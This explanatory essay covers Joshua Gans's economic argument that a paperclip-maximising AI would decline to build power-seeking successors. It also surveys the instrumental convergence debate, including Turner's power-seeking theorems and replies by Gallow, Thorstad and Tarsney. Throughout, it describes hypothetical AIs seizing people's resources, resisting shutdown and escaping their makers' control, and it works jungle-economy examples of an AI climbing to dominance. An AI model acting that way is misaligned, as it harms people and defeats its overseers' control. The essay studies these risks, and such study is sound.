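# Power-seeking sub-goals and successor systems: the economic argument about self-improving AI

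## The paperclip thought experiment and the economist's reply

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make the next AI systems more capable, which then do the same. Writers on AI have long worried that this process could end with a machine far more capable than any person, which takes resources and control away from people in pursuit of whatever goal someone gave it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans accepted most of the premises behind that worry but thought that one step was missing. In his model, an AI can improve itself only by creating another AI, which it can control no better than people can control the first. An AI that sees far enough ahead will therefore build a helper that does research, but not one whose job is to acquire power, because that helper could take the first AI's resources.

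The reply makes little sense without the story it answers, which is about paperclips.

### The AI that makes paperclips

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip story in 2003 and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone programs an AI to make as many paperclips as it can. The AI learns better ways of making them and keeps learning until it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person at nearly every kind of thinking. Today's paperclip factories need certain metals and have no use for a wheat field, but a superintelligent AI might work out how to make paperclips from almost anything, which would make the field raw material. The field's owners want to keep it, so the AI takes it from them. It also acts to protect itself, because people may try to switch it off and it would then make no more paperclips. In Bostrom's telling, it converts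 first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Nobody in the story programs the AI to hate people or to rule them. Bostrom picked a trivial goal on purpose, to show that an arbitrary one is enough. Philosophers separate two kinds of goal here. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, which in this case is paperclips. An instrumental sub-goal is what an agent pursues only because it helps with its final goal: metal, electricity, staying switched on. Power, which for Gans means the ability to take resources from others, is an instrumental sub-goal of the paperclip AI. (To say that such an AI "wants" metal is shorthand. It means that the AI picks whichever action it expects to yield the most paperclips, and it implies nothing about feelings.)

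Asking for a fixed number of paperclips may not solve the problem, as Gans explains, following Bostrom. Suppose the AI's goal is one million, and it makes a million and counts them correctly. A careful reasoner never puts the chance of a miscount at exactly zero, and this AI has nothing else to do with its resources, so reducing that chance further is always worth doing. It makes spares if the goal is at least a million, and builds more and more computing machinery to check the count if the goal is exactly a million. It might also treat people using up the paperclips as a threat to its goal. A programmer could add a penalty for further checking to the goal, but would have to set it correctly for a machine whose options the programmer cannot foresee, which looks like the original difficulty.

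Bostrom called this difficulty the control problem. The people who build a superintelligence need to ensure that it does not harm their interests. They have to solve this problem before the AI becomes superintelligent, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping what it pursues. The second approach aims at alignment, which means that an AI pursues what its maker wants it to pursue. The maker is usually a person, but in Gans's argument it can also be an AI, and most of what is new in the argument comes from that case.

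The story has become known well beyond philosophy. In *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), a column for general readers, Gans credited it with prompting Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk to express concern about an existential threat, and mentioned a popular phone game that explains the idea. He complained that economists had paid it little attention, although its underlying ideas were "profoundly economic".

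### Machines that design better machines

Bostrom's story needs an account of how a machine that runs a factory becomes one that can overpower everyone. The usual account goes back to a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good (Gans dates it to 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

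A machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual also, by definition, surpasses them at designing machines. Good's reasoning establishes this ability but leaves open how large each round of improvement would be and whether the machine would choose to build a better one. Gans's argument is about that choice and the AI's incentives, whereas growth models of recursive self-improvement are about how fast capability or output would rise once AI systems do the research.

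The name "recursive self-improvement" came later (Gans cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, both writing in 2007), and the "self" in it is ambiguous. An AI might build a separate machine that is better than itself, as Good described, or it might rewrite its own code and carry on as something new. In either case, "the initial AI" means the AI that decides whether to build or become another AI, and "the successor" means the AI that results.

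As an economist, Gans saw nothing odd in an AI that builds its own replacement. He compared it to creative destruction, the process in which better products and firms push out older ones. If only paperclips count, the initial AI has no reason to preserve itself for its own sake, and it will let a successor that produces more of them replace it. A problem arises only if the successor might do something other than make paperclips.

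### The principal-agent problem

Economists usually analyze that kind of trouble as a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct the principal cannot fully check.

Suppose, for example, that a homeowner hires an estate agent to sell her house on a 2 per cent commission. If they wait another month, they might get £10,000 more. The owner would keep £9,800 and the agent would earn £200 for a month of extra viewings, so he advises her to accept the current offer. He may be right, but she has trouble telling because she lacks his knowledge of the market. She can promise him a bigger share of anything above a target price, or pay for a second valuation. These measures bring his interests closer to hers but don't fully align them. She can tolerate the remaining difference because a disappointing sale costs her only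 part of the price and she can always dismiss him.

The control problem is a principal-agent problem in which the agent is superintelligent, as many people had noticed before Gans. Gans thought the economist's usual remedies do not carry over. They are imperfect in theory and in practice, and the risk they leave is tolerable when only a house is at stake but intolerable when the agent can take everything. A superintelligent AI that foresees dismissal will act to prevent it. Gans thought the only certain remedy was to remove the agent's power to act at all, which for a superintelligence means never switching it on.

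He did not expect people to show that restraint. A few days after the paper came out, he described it in a post on his blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), where he took it as given that some human will activate such an AI regardless. If people can neither control the AI nor keep from building it, any safety has to come from the AI's own choices. That is unpromising because this AI cares only about paperclips, and Gans did not assume that it has any concern for people.

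### The argument in five steps

Gans noticed a second act of delegation in Bostrom's story. People delegate paperclip-making to an AI and lose control of it. The AI then has to become powerful, and if it does so by creating another AI, it becomes a principal too. The story treats people's problem of controlling the first AI as insoluble but doesn't address how that AI would control the one it creates.

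1. The AI wants resources, because more resources mean more paperclips. It can get more out of what it already has, by finding better methods, or it can take what belongs to others.
2. To get better at either, it must create a new AI. Gans assumes this outright. His reason is specialisation: as with human workers, an AI devoted to one task will get better at it, and faster, than an AI that does everything.
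3. The new AI needs a sub-goal. It might look for ways to turn wood into something that serves as metal, which makes it what Gans calls a research AI. Or it might attack existing buildings and pull them down for their metal, which makes it a power-accumulation AI.
4. A successor that seeks power would escape its maker. It ends up stronger than the initial AI, and it has a use of its own for everything that the initial AI holds.
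5. So the maker refrains. An AI that foresees the fourth step compares some paperclips with none and leaves the power-accumulation AI unbuilt.

Gans calls that restraint self-regulation. The initial AI continues to build research AIs, though, because they cannot seize anything.

In his Digitopoly post, Gans considers a paperclip AI that builds a fighting machine as a separate AI and keeps the off-switch as a precaution. In Bostrom's story, people held an off-switch for the paperclip AI, and this failed because the AI treated whoever held the switch as a threat. The fighting machine has the same reason to turn on the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI could instead develop the fighting abilities within itself, but its own goal might then change without its noticing. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control before it went ahead.

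If the argument works, an AI with an ordinary goal will not seek power through a successor, but a person could still give an AI the goal of power from the start. In his column, Gans called this the greater risk, and an "old-fashioned" one.

### Which steps are in dispute

Critics can accept the first step for the sake of argument, as Gans does, but whether the AI systems people actually train would pursue resources this single-mindedly is a separate question.

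The argument depends heavily on the second step, as Gans acknowledges. He allows that an AI might be able to improve as one integrated whole, learning while staying committed to its original goal. In that case, no second control problem arises and the paperclip catastrophe is possible again. Gans writes that he cannot settle in the paper whether such an AI is possible, and he asks AI researchers and philosophers to work on the question.

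Gans describes the third step in two ways. In the paper, the initial AI switches on a separate specialist whose goal differs from its own. In the column, it rewrites its code and becomes a new AI that keeps the single-minded goal and adds sub-goals to it. A successor that still cares about paperclips has less obvious reason to rob a maker that also cares about them, so the argument may hold for one version but not the other.

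The fourth step depends on whether an AI could give its successor exactly the goal it intends, which people cannot do for an AI. Gans himself raises the objection that it could, but thinks an AI would find the task about as hard as people do. The fifth step is disputed because an AI that considers betrayal far from certain might decide that the risk is worth taking. The legal scholar Peter Salib has since argued in the other direction, making the wider claim that AIs will not want to improve themselves at all.

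### How the paper reached print

Gans posted *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* to the preprint server arXiv in November 2017. In a blog post on 15 November, he called the argument preliminary and warned that it had not been peer reviewed. In February 2018 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation whose working papers economists read widely, issued it as working paper 24352. This was not an endorsement, because the NBER circulates working papers for discussion and comment without peer review, according to the notice on the title page. The column followed on 10 June 2018 at VoxEU, a site where economists present their research to a wider public.

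The article did not appear in a journal until 2026, when *AI & Society* published it (volume 41, issue 4, ten pages). Economists and critics cite two of its assumptions by their working-paper labels, A1 (an AI can improve only by employing other AIs with targeted goals) and A2 (gaining power requires an AI with power-accumulation capabilities). The propositions are also numbered in the working paper.

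Gans has continued to treat the question as open. His working paper offers conditions that "may, if true, give some assurances". His later paper, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, published in *Management Science* in 2025, presumes that the risks of artificial general intelligence are real. It asks whether funders who care about safety more than profit could minimise the harm by setting up their own developer. Gans concludes that they could not, because for-profit firms would still release unrestricted products.

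## Power as the ability to take resources

In most economic models, goods change hands only when both sides agree. These models cannot represent the central event of the paperclip story, in which an AI takes a wheat field from owners who want to keep it. Gans therefore used the "jungle" model from Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), in which resources go to whoever can take them.

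### The jungle economy

The jungle has a fixed stock of goods and a set of agents with a strict order of strength, which everyone knows. A stronger agent can take anything that a weaker agent holds. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker agent.

Suppose there are three people and three houses, and each person can live in only one house. The strongest takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes whichever of the other two he prefers, and the weakest gets the last one, even if he owned the best one beforehand. The result is efficient in the economist's sense, because no swap could help one person without hurting another. This is a weak standard, since an economy in which one agent owns everything can also meet it. In his closing comments, Rubinstein called the paper a rhetorical exercise about the message economics students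 receive when they learn to admire markets.

Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a later book chapter also titled *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, count seniority, rhetoric and charm as kinds of strength, along with physical strength. This matters for an AI because it might persuade people to give up their property.

Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately left out where strength comes from, what it costs to use, and whether weaker agents can join forces. They noted that the standard market model likewise leaves out the origin of people's wealth and the cost of enforcing property rights. They also assumed that each agent can consume only a limited amount. Without that limit, they wrote, the strongest agent would get everything and the equilibrium would be uninteresting. Gans is interested in that case because a paperclip AI would always want more resources.

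Gans also needed an agent that can rob many others at once. The original definition of equilibrium considers only what an agent could gain by robbing one weaker agent. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) showed why this is too narrow. Suppose a strong agent values shoes only in pairs, while one weaker agent holds a left shoe and another holds the right one. Under the original definition, the strong agent leaves both shoes because neither is worth taking alone. If she can rob both owners, she takes the pair. Gans uses a definition extended to allow this, which suits a machine that may need steel from one person and electricity from another.

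### An AI stronger than everyone

Gans places people on a line from s = 0 (the weakest) to s = 1 (the strongest). The person at s holds f(s) units of a single resource, and the AI starts with none. Under Proposition 1 of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, if the AI is stronger than every person and could still use the last unit in existence to make more paperclips, the only equilibrium is one where the AI holds everything. As long as anyone else has a unit, the AI can take it and gains by doing so.

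An AI that ran out of uses for resources would stop taking them, and Gans infers that people would keep the remainder. But Houba and colleagues found equilibria in which the strongest agent keeps goods that are useless to her. She has no reason to give them up, and nobody else can take them. An AI with limited wants might therefore still leave people short of resources if it already held more than it needed.

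With current technology, a paperclip-making AI would have no reason to take a wheat field, and Proposition 1 does not explain why it ever would. Gans therefore lets the AI do research. It uses θ units of resources to improve its technology, which allows it to draw on r(θ) units in total and leaves r(θ) − θ for paperclips. It continues until one more unit of research brings only one more unit into use (r′(θ) = 1), unless all the world's resources are in use before then.

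Suppose the world contains 100 units of resources and r(θ) = 12√θ. The AI uses 36 units for research, which gives it access to 72 in total. It makes paperclips from the other 36 and has no use for the remaining 28. If its research is about twice as productive, with r(θ) = 25√θ, it needs only 16 units of research to use all 100, leaving nothing for people to live on.

### When power has a price

The AI has so far had its strength for free. Gans thinks this is unrealistic, because an AI that someone has just switched on to make paperclips has no special means of taking things or of protecting what it has. He starts it at s = 0 and makes it buy power. Reaching rank y costs c(y) units, and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. At rank y, the AI takes everything that people below y hold. It chooses y to maximise

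∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y),

which is what it takes minus what it spends on becoming able to take it. Power does not appear in the AI's final goal, so the AI buys power only for the resources that come with it.

If people hold 100 units, spread evenly, then f(s) = 100 and an AI of rank y takes 100y. We can compare a world where power is easier to acquire, with c(y) = 30y², to one where it is harder, with c(y) = 80y².

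| Rank y | Units taken | Net gain if c(y) = 30y² | Net gain if c(y) = 80y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 23.1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 42.5 | 30 |
| 0.625 | 62.5 | 50.8 | 31.25 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 58.1 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 20 |

When gaining power requires few resources, the AI outranks everyone (y = 1). It takes all 100 units, spends 30 of them on power and nets 70. When gaining power requires more, the AI stops at y = 0.625, where it takes 62.5 units, spends half of them on power and nets 31.25. The strongest 37.5 per cent of people keep their holdings because outranking them would use more resources than they own.

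The AI keeps climbing as long as the next person up holds more than it costs to outrank them, or f(y) > c′(y). In the low-cost case, the marginal cost of climbing reaches only 60 at the top, below the holdings of 100, so the AI climbs all the way. In the high-cost case, the marginal cost reaches 100 at y = 0.625, and the AI stops there. For costs of the form ky², the AI takes everything if k is 50 or less.

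Proposition 2 gives two sets of conditions, and Gans proves that either is enough to send the AI to y = 1:

- f′(s) ≤ c″(s) at every rank, and f(1) > c′(1); or
- f(s) > c′(s) at every rank.

Proposition 2 reduces to the requirement that everyone, from weakest to strongest, is worth taking resources from, because any case that meets its upper line also meets the lower one. Let g(s) = f(s) − c′(s) be the net gain from climbing past the person at s. If f′(s) ≤ c″(s) everywhere, then g never rises as s increases, so it is smallest at s = 1. If f(1) > c′(1) as well, that smallest value is positive, so g is positive at every rank, which is the lower line.

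This is sufficient for a catastrophe but not necessary. Suppose the strong are also rich, with f(s) = 200s, so that people still hold 100 units in total, and let c(y) = 60y. An AI that reaches only 0.3 loses 9 units, because the weakest people own too little to make up for the effort. It breaks even at 0.6 and gains 40 units at the maximum of 1. The AI would want to take everything, even though many people are not worth robbing individually. Whether it could do so depends on whether it can cover the early losses.

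### Starting from nothing

Gans also requires the AI to fund each increase in power from resources it has already taken. At rank 0 it has taken nothing, so he concludes that c(0) must be zero, which lets the AI take the weakest person's resources without spending any.

Suppose instead that power has a fixed starting cost of 5 units, so that c(y) = 5 + 30y². The full increase in power would still net the AI 65 units, but it cannot pay the initial 5, so its power stays at its current level.

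Without the fixed cost, a tiny gift is enough to start the AI's rise to the top rank. With 0.003 units, the AI can reach rank 0.01, which brings in 1 unit. That unit is enough to reach a rank of about 0.18, where the AI has taken 18 units, and those are enough for a rank of about 0.78. It then has far more than the 30 units it needs to reach the top.

A fixed cost stops an AI only if it cannot get 5 units some other way. As Gans notes, philosophers usually suppose that the AI persuades people to give it resources or trades services for them. The owner of a paperclip factory would presumably also give the AI some metal and electricity. A fixed cost therefore seems to delay the AI rather than stop it, unless people monitor what the AI earns and how it spends the money.

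### People who join forces

The ban on coalitions probably helps the AI more than any other assumption in the model. Proposition 1 requires the AI to be stronger than each person, but the difference can be slight, and people usually deal with a slightly stronger aggressor by joining forces.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) worked out when agents can take resources from others. In their model, allies combine their strengths, and a group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone else and divide the resources. For example, if four agents have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones have 12 of the total 22, so together they can eliminate the strongest.

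The three allies can also rely on each other. Any two of them could throw out the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it foresees being left alone with a stronger partner that no longer needs it. The agent with strength 10 cannot tempt two of them away either, because it is stronger than any two together and they expect it to discard them later. If its strength were above 12, it could win alone and the alliance would be useless.

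If people can combine like this, Proposition 1 is sure to hold only for an AI stronger than all of them together. A superintelligence might eventually be that strong, but the AI in Proposition 2 starts at zero and passes through every rank first. People would have the best chance of stopping it early, when it has robbed only the weakest, though the others may not yet feel threatened.

An AI's rise in power looks more dangerous to bystanders when robbing others makes it stronger. James Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) models a world in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one without loss, and power can depend on wealth. Some divisions of wealth are still stable and amount to a balance of power. In such a world, people the AI cannot yet rob have a selfish reason to protect those it can.

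Coalitions can also help the AI. When Acemoglu and colleagues change the strengths to 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest agents unite and eliminate the weakest. If the AI were the strongest agent, it would have human allies.

Alliances among many near-equals are fragile, too. *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) studies agents who care only about their rank in society, which depends on their own strength and that of their coalition. Suppose there are seven nearly equal agents, numbered from strongest to weakest, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the ruling group. Agents 3, 5 and 7 can all move up by expelling agent 1, who falls from first place to sixth. With more than six such agents, some group can gain by breaking away from any arrangement. Fear of the next move may hold the ruling group together, because after the expulsion, agents 1, 2, 4 and 6 could unite and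 push the three rebels to the bottom. People facing an AI would need to look at least that far ahead.

### Fighting and defence

Houba and colleagues explain that nobody fights in the jungle model because the weaker agent knows it would lose and gives in to avoid a costly conflict. This depends on everyone knowing who is stronger. Rubinstein comments that societies avoid fights partly through rituals that help people recognise this. A new AI has no place in those rituals, so people might underestimate it and resist, or it might overestimate itself and attack.

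The cost c(y) covers gaining power but not using it. Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of whatever the AI seizes. In the cheap case, the AI still gains maximum power but nets 50 units instead of 70. In the expensive case, it stops at y = 0.5 instead of 0.625 and nets 20 units. Conflict costs therefore protect some people when power is already expensive, but only add to the waste when it is cheap.

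People can also spend resources on making power harder to get. If they could raise the amount needed to get power from the example's low figure to its high one, the strongest 37.5 per cent would keep their property, while everyone else would still lose everything. In this example only the strong have a selfish reason to spend resources on defence, and they lose that reason if the defence uses more than the 37.5 units it saves.

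People in Gans's model hold their resources passively, but other economic models let them respond. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) reviewed work on how people divide resources between producing things and taking them when property rights are costly to enforce. Skaperdas modeled that choice in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992). He found that conflict is not inevitable even when the parties meet only once, and that cooperation can coexist with one party dominating the other. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because humans may be the dominated party in a peaceful arrangement.

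In other models, whoever already holds the property has the advantage. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) describes a 2006 model by Catherine Hafer in which existing landholders gain a systematic advantage over time, although attackers and defenders have the same technology. People are the existing landholders in the paperclip story, but it is unclear how much this advantage would help them against an attacker with far better technology.

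### Trade under threat

People in Gans's model hold a fixed stock, so robbing them costs the AI no future income. Real people produce things and buy services. Suppose the AI could earn 40 units by trading with them, but would lose that income if it robbed them. It would then trade in the expensive case, where robbery nets only 31.25, but still rob them in the cheap case, where robbery nets 70.

An AI might also seize some resources and then trade. Houba and Luttens limit what the stronger agent can seize and let the two agents trade afterwards. In their example, there are 4 units of each of two goods, and the stronger agent starts with nothing. The best bundle she can seize for her own use is 2 units of one good and about 2.67 of the other. She chooses that bundle only if she expects to have no bargaining power in the trade that follows.

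If she can dictate the terms of trade, she does better by seizing 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. She likes this bundle less, but it leaves the weaker agent with 3 units of one good and none of the other, so he is more desperate to trade. After the exchange, she has 3.25 units of each good and he has 0.75 of each. She gets the whole gain from the exchange, and he is no better off than he was just after the robbery. The exchange is voluntary only in that he could refuse it, and he accepts terms he would have rejected before the robbery.

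At the end of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans argues that an AI without power can obtain resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence cannot make people worse off. But the line between trade and power is blurry in the paper, because he earlier lists "innovative ways of trading for resources" among the methods of appropriation in which an AI could invest. A very persuasive AI might convince the owner of the wheat field to sell it at a price the owner later regrets.

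Even a fair trade can hurt someone who is not part of it. An AI that buys steel at the market price steals nothing, but its purchase raises the price for a builder who needs the same steel.

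## Why a goal-directed AI might come to seek power

The AI in Gans's model acquires power because power brings resources, and it can always use more resources. Gans took this idea from Bostrom and accepted it for the sake of argument. But if AIs with ordinary goals had little reason to seek power, self-regulation would protect people from something unlikely to happen anyway.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

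Bostrom's reason for expecting a paperclip AI to seek power applies to an AI with almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same sub-goals, because the same few things help achieve nearly all final goals. Steve Omohundro argued for the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave it its usual form in a 2012 article and restated it in *Superintelligence*.

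Omohundro and Bostrom both expected an AI to try to survive, keep its goals from changing, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom's 2014 list, as the philosopher Gallow gives it in *Instrumental Divergence*, consists of self-preservation, goal preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Philosophers still dispute individual items. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of the five, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) rejects it on the grounds that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting anything it still cares about.

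Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about power itself, but later writers made it central. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of the listed sub-goals are ways of getting or keeping power. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, and money or computing equipment helps with almost any project.

Bostrom's 2012 statement moves quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two, and adds that an agent might pursue some power without pursuing enough to ruin anyone. With one more step, about whether the AI works out that power would help, the argument looks like this:

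1. For most final goals, an agent with more power is more likely to achieve its goal.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will notice this.
3. An AI that notices it will seek power, even at the expense of others.
4. So a sufficiently capable AI will probably seek power at the expense of others, whatever its final goal.

Tarsney adds that for power-seeking to lead to catastrophe, the AI's makers must also be unable to ensure before release that they have trained the tendency out, and the AI must be capable enough to do great harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that several arguments and case studies strongly suggest that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge "no matter the initial goal".

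### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show mathematically that power helps with most goals. They studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each one. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

A smaller version of their example has only three final states. An AI can switch itself off permanently, or stay on and then choose between room A and room B, where it remains for good. The three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which state carries which reward, so there are six possible assignments.

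| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. With nine rooms instead of two, it would be best in nine cases out of ten. The AI stays on only because doing so leads to more of the possible destinations than shutting down does, so it doesn't need to fear death.

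Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. Suppose an AI can either be off or stay on and choose between two rooms, and each of these three outcomes carries a random reward between 0 and 1. Being off is worth 1/2 on average. Staying on is worth 2/3, the average of the better of two random draws. An AI that stays on therefore has more power by this definition.

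Their theorems extend the count to much larger environments. They cover cases where the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of every future open to it after another. If any set of rewards is reshuffled among the states in every possible way, then under some technical conditions the action with more futures is optimal in at least as many of the reshufflings as the other. For agents that care about their long-run average reward, this means that most sets of rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules but ignoring the usual score. Most ways of assigning rewards still make it best to avoid the ghosts, because death leads to a single frozen screen, while survival leaves thousands of other outcomes possible.

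An agent can sometimes do better by choosing less power, even by this definition. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to three destinations and the other leads more directly to only two of them. The path with three destinations gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best path for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest.

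Turner and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their theorems, which concern optimal policies and assume that the agent can observe everything relevant. Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and full observation is seldom possible outside games. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

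### Whether the count predicts anything

Thorstad thinks we can learn little from the theorems about how an actual AI would behave. To see one of his objections, suppose we replace the off state in the example above with Dreamland, a set of ten connected states in which the AI only counts sheep and from which it can never return to the rooms. Ten of the twelve final states are now harmless, so by the same reasoning most goals favour going to Dreamland. If that is right, people can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If instead a sensible AI would regard the ten states as much the same, then counting states was already a poor guide to its behaviour in the original example.

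A defender could answer that some ways of counting are better than others. Unlike an AI that counts sheep, one that keeps running can change the world in many ways that a goal might be about. This seems a fair reply, but it relies on a judgement about which differences goals are likely to concern, and the theorems don't provide that judgement.

Thorstad's objection about training seems harder to answer. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we reassign those four numbers to the acts in every possible way, a crime comes out best in three quarters of the cases. That does not give Thorstad a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not pick his values by shuffling them. Adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous either. Developers likewise train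 an AI towards particular goals, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

Training can, however, produce a goal other than the intended one. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that coincided with the rewarded one during training but differs from it. Thorstad replies that the known examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to a goal that would lead an AI to disempower humanity. How far learned goals can differ from intended ones in more capable systems is an empirical question that counting can't settle.

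### Useful to have, costly to get

Gallow makes a simpler point, using money as an example. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to fail and what else the agent could do instead.

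He tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. We know nothing about Sia's desires, so he treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. If Sia faces a single decision between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one is to acquire resources and the other is to dance the Macarena. This is because for every set of desires that favours the first act, an equally likely mirror image favours the second. Sia's desires may also concern the act itself. For example, an AI that calculates digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take over the world.

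Gallow does find three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her current desires (at least in many simple cases), and towards acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others, and that taking a prize ends the game. There is only a one in five chance that she likes today's prize best, so she will probably wait.

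The bias towards later choices resembles what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive to survive. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so if she picks a plan in advance and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

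Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that most of Gallow's paper concerns single decisions, whereas an AI that set out to gain power would make many decisions in sequence. They think his short treatment of sequences is compatible with instrumental convergence. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow himself said that the place to object was how he spread probability over Sia's desires. That does look like the weak point, because developers don't draw an AI's desires at random, and an AI trained to run a business will have a use for money far more often than Sia does.

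Tarsney, writing partly in reply to Gallow and Thorstad, reaches a conclusion between theirs and Bostrom's. He describes an agent's position by the range of probabilities it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that position also extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. But real choices usually involve giving something up, and it may then be impossible to say which position is more powerful.

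Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where it succeeds five times in six. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where it succeeds half the time instead of a third. So we can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goal.

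This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about an AI with a good chance of dominating everyone than about one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky. The AI at the top rank of Gans's model is close to the first case, but it has to give something up to reach that rank.

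### Goals with a limit

Gallow argues that if Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, she has no reason to make herself smarter or hoard resources, because doing so would only delay the delivery.

The paperclip AI differs because its goal is open-ended. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use this term for goals without limits in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, and contrast them with closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight. Extreme power helps with many open-ended goals because there is always more to do, but it would do little for a goal like having fun tonight.

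A limit on quantity alone may not be enough, since Bostrom's AI with a target of a million paperclips never stops checking its count. Sia likewise has a reason to keep checking after she delivers the milk, because if the carton turned out to be missing, a late delivery would still be better than none.

Most people stop checking whether they have met a goal because they have other things to do. Someone who has counted the chairs for a party twice would rather start cooking than count them again. An AI with several goals might stop for the same reason. But if all its goals were of the same limited kind and it had already met them, it could spend its time rechecking each one.

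A deadline works better. If the goal is to deliver milk within the next ten minutes, nothing Sia does in the eleventh minute can change whether she succeeded. The same is true of a goal to make a million paperclips by midnight. A distant deadline gives less protection, because an AI with fifty years to meet its target could spend the first ten gaining power. As a related precaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest building AIs that can plan only a short way ahead.

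Suppose an AI has to make exactly a million paperclips every year. After thousands of recounts, the chance that it has miscounted might be one in a billion. Seizing the Earth to build more checking machinery would lower that chance slightly. But if there is even a one in a thousand chance that people would resist and shut down the factory, the attempt would make the AI less likely to meet next year's target. The AI therefore has a reason not to try, but only if it could lose. A yearly target with no final year also gives it a lasting reason to stay switched on and protect its factory.

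Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect developers to build AIs with open-ended goals anyway, because they have strong incentives to. A company would probably rather have an AI that keeps increasing its profits than one that stops at midnight. The possibility of limited goals therefore shows that Bengio and colleagues' claim, "no matter the initial goal", is too strong, but not that people will be safe in practice.

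### Noticing that power would help

An AI might never recognize that power would help it achieve its goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an AI that acts on competing habits rather than a single goal. Some training methods reinforce whatever actions worked in similar situations before, which could produce habits that each apply only in a certain context. An AI with a habit of fixing errors in computer code might fix them very well without ever considering who controls the computers.

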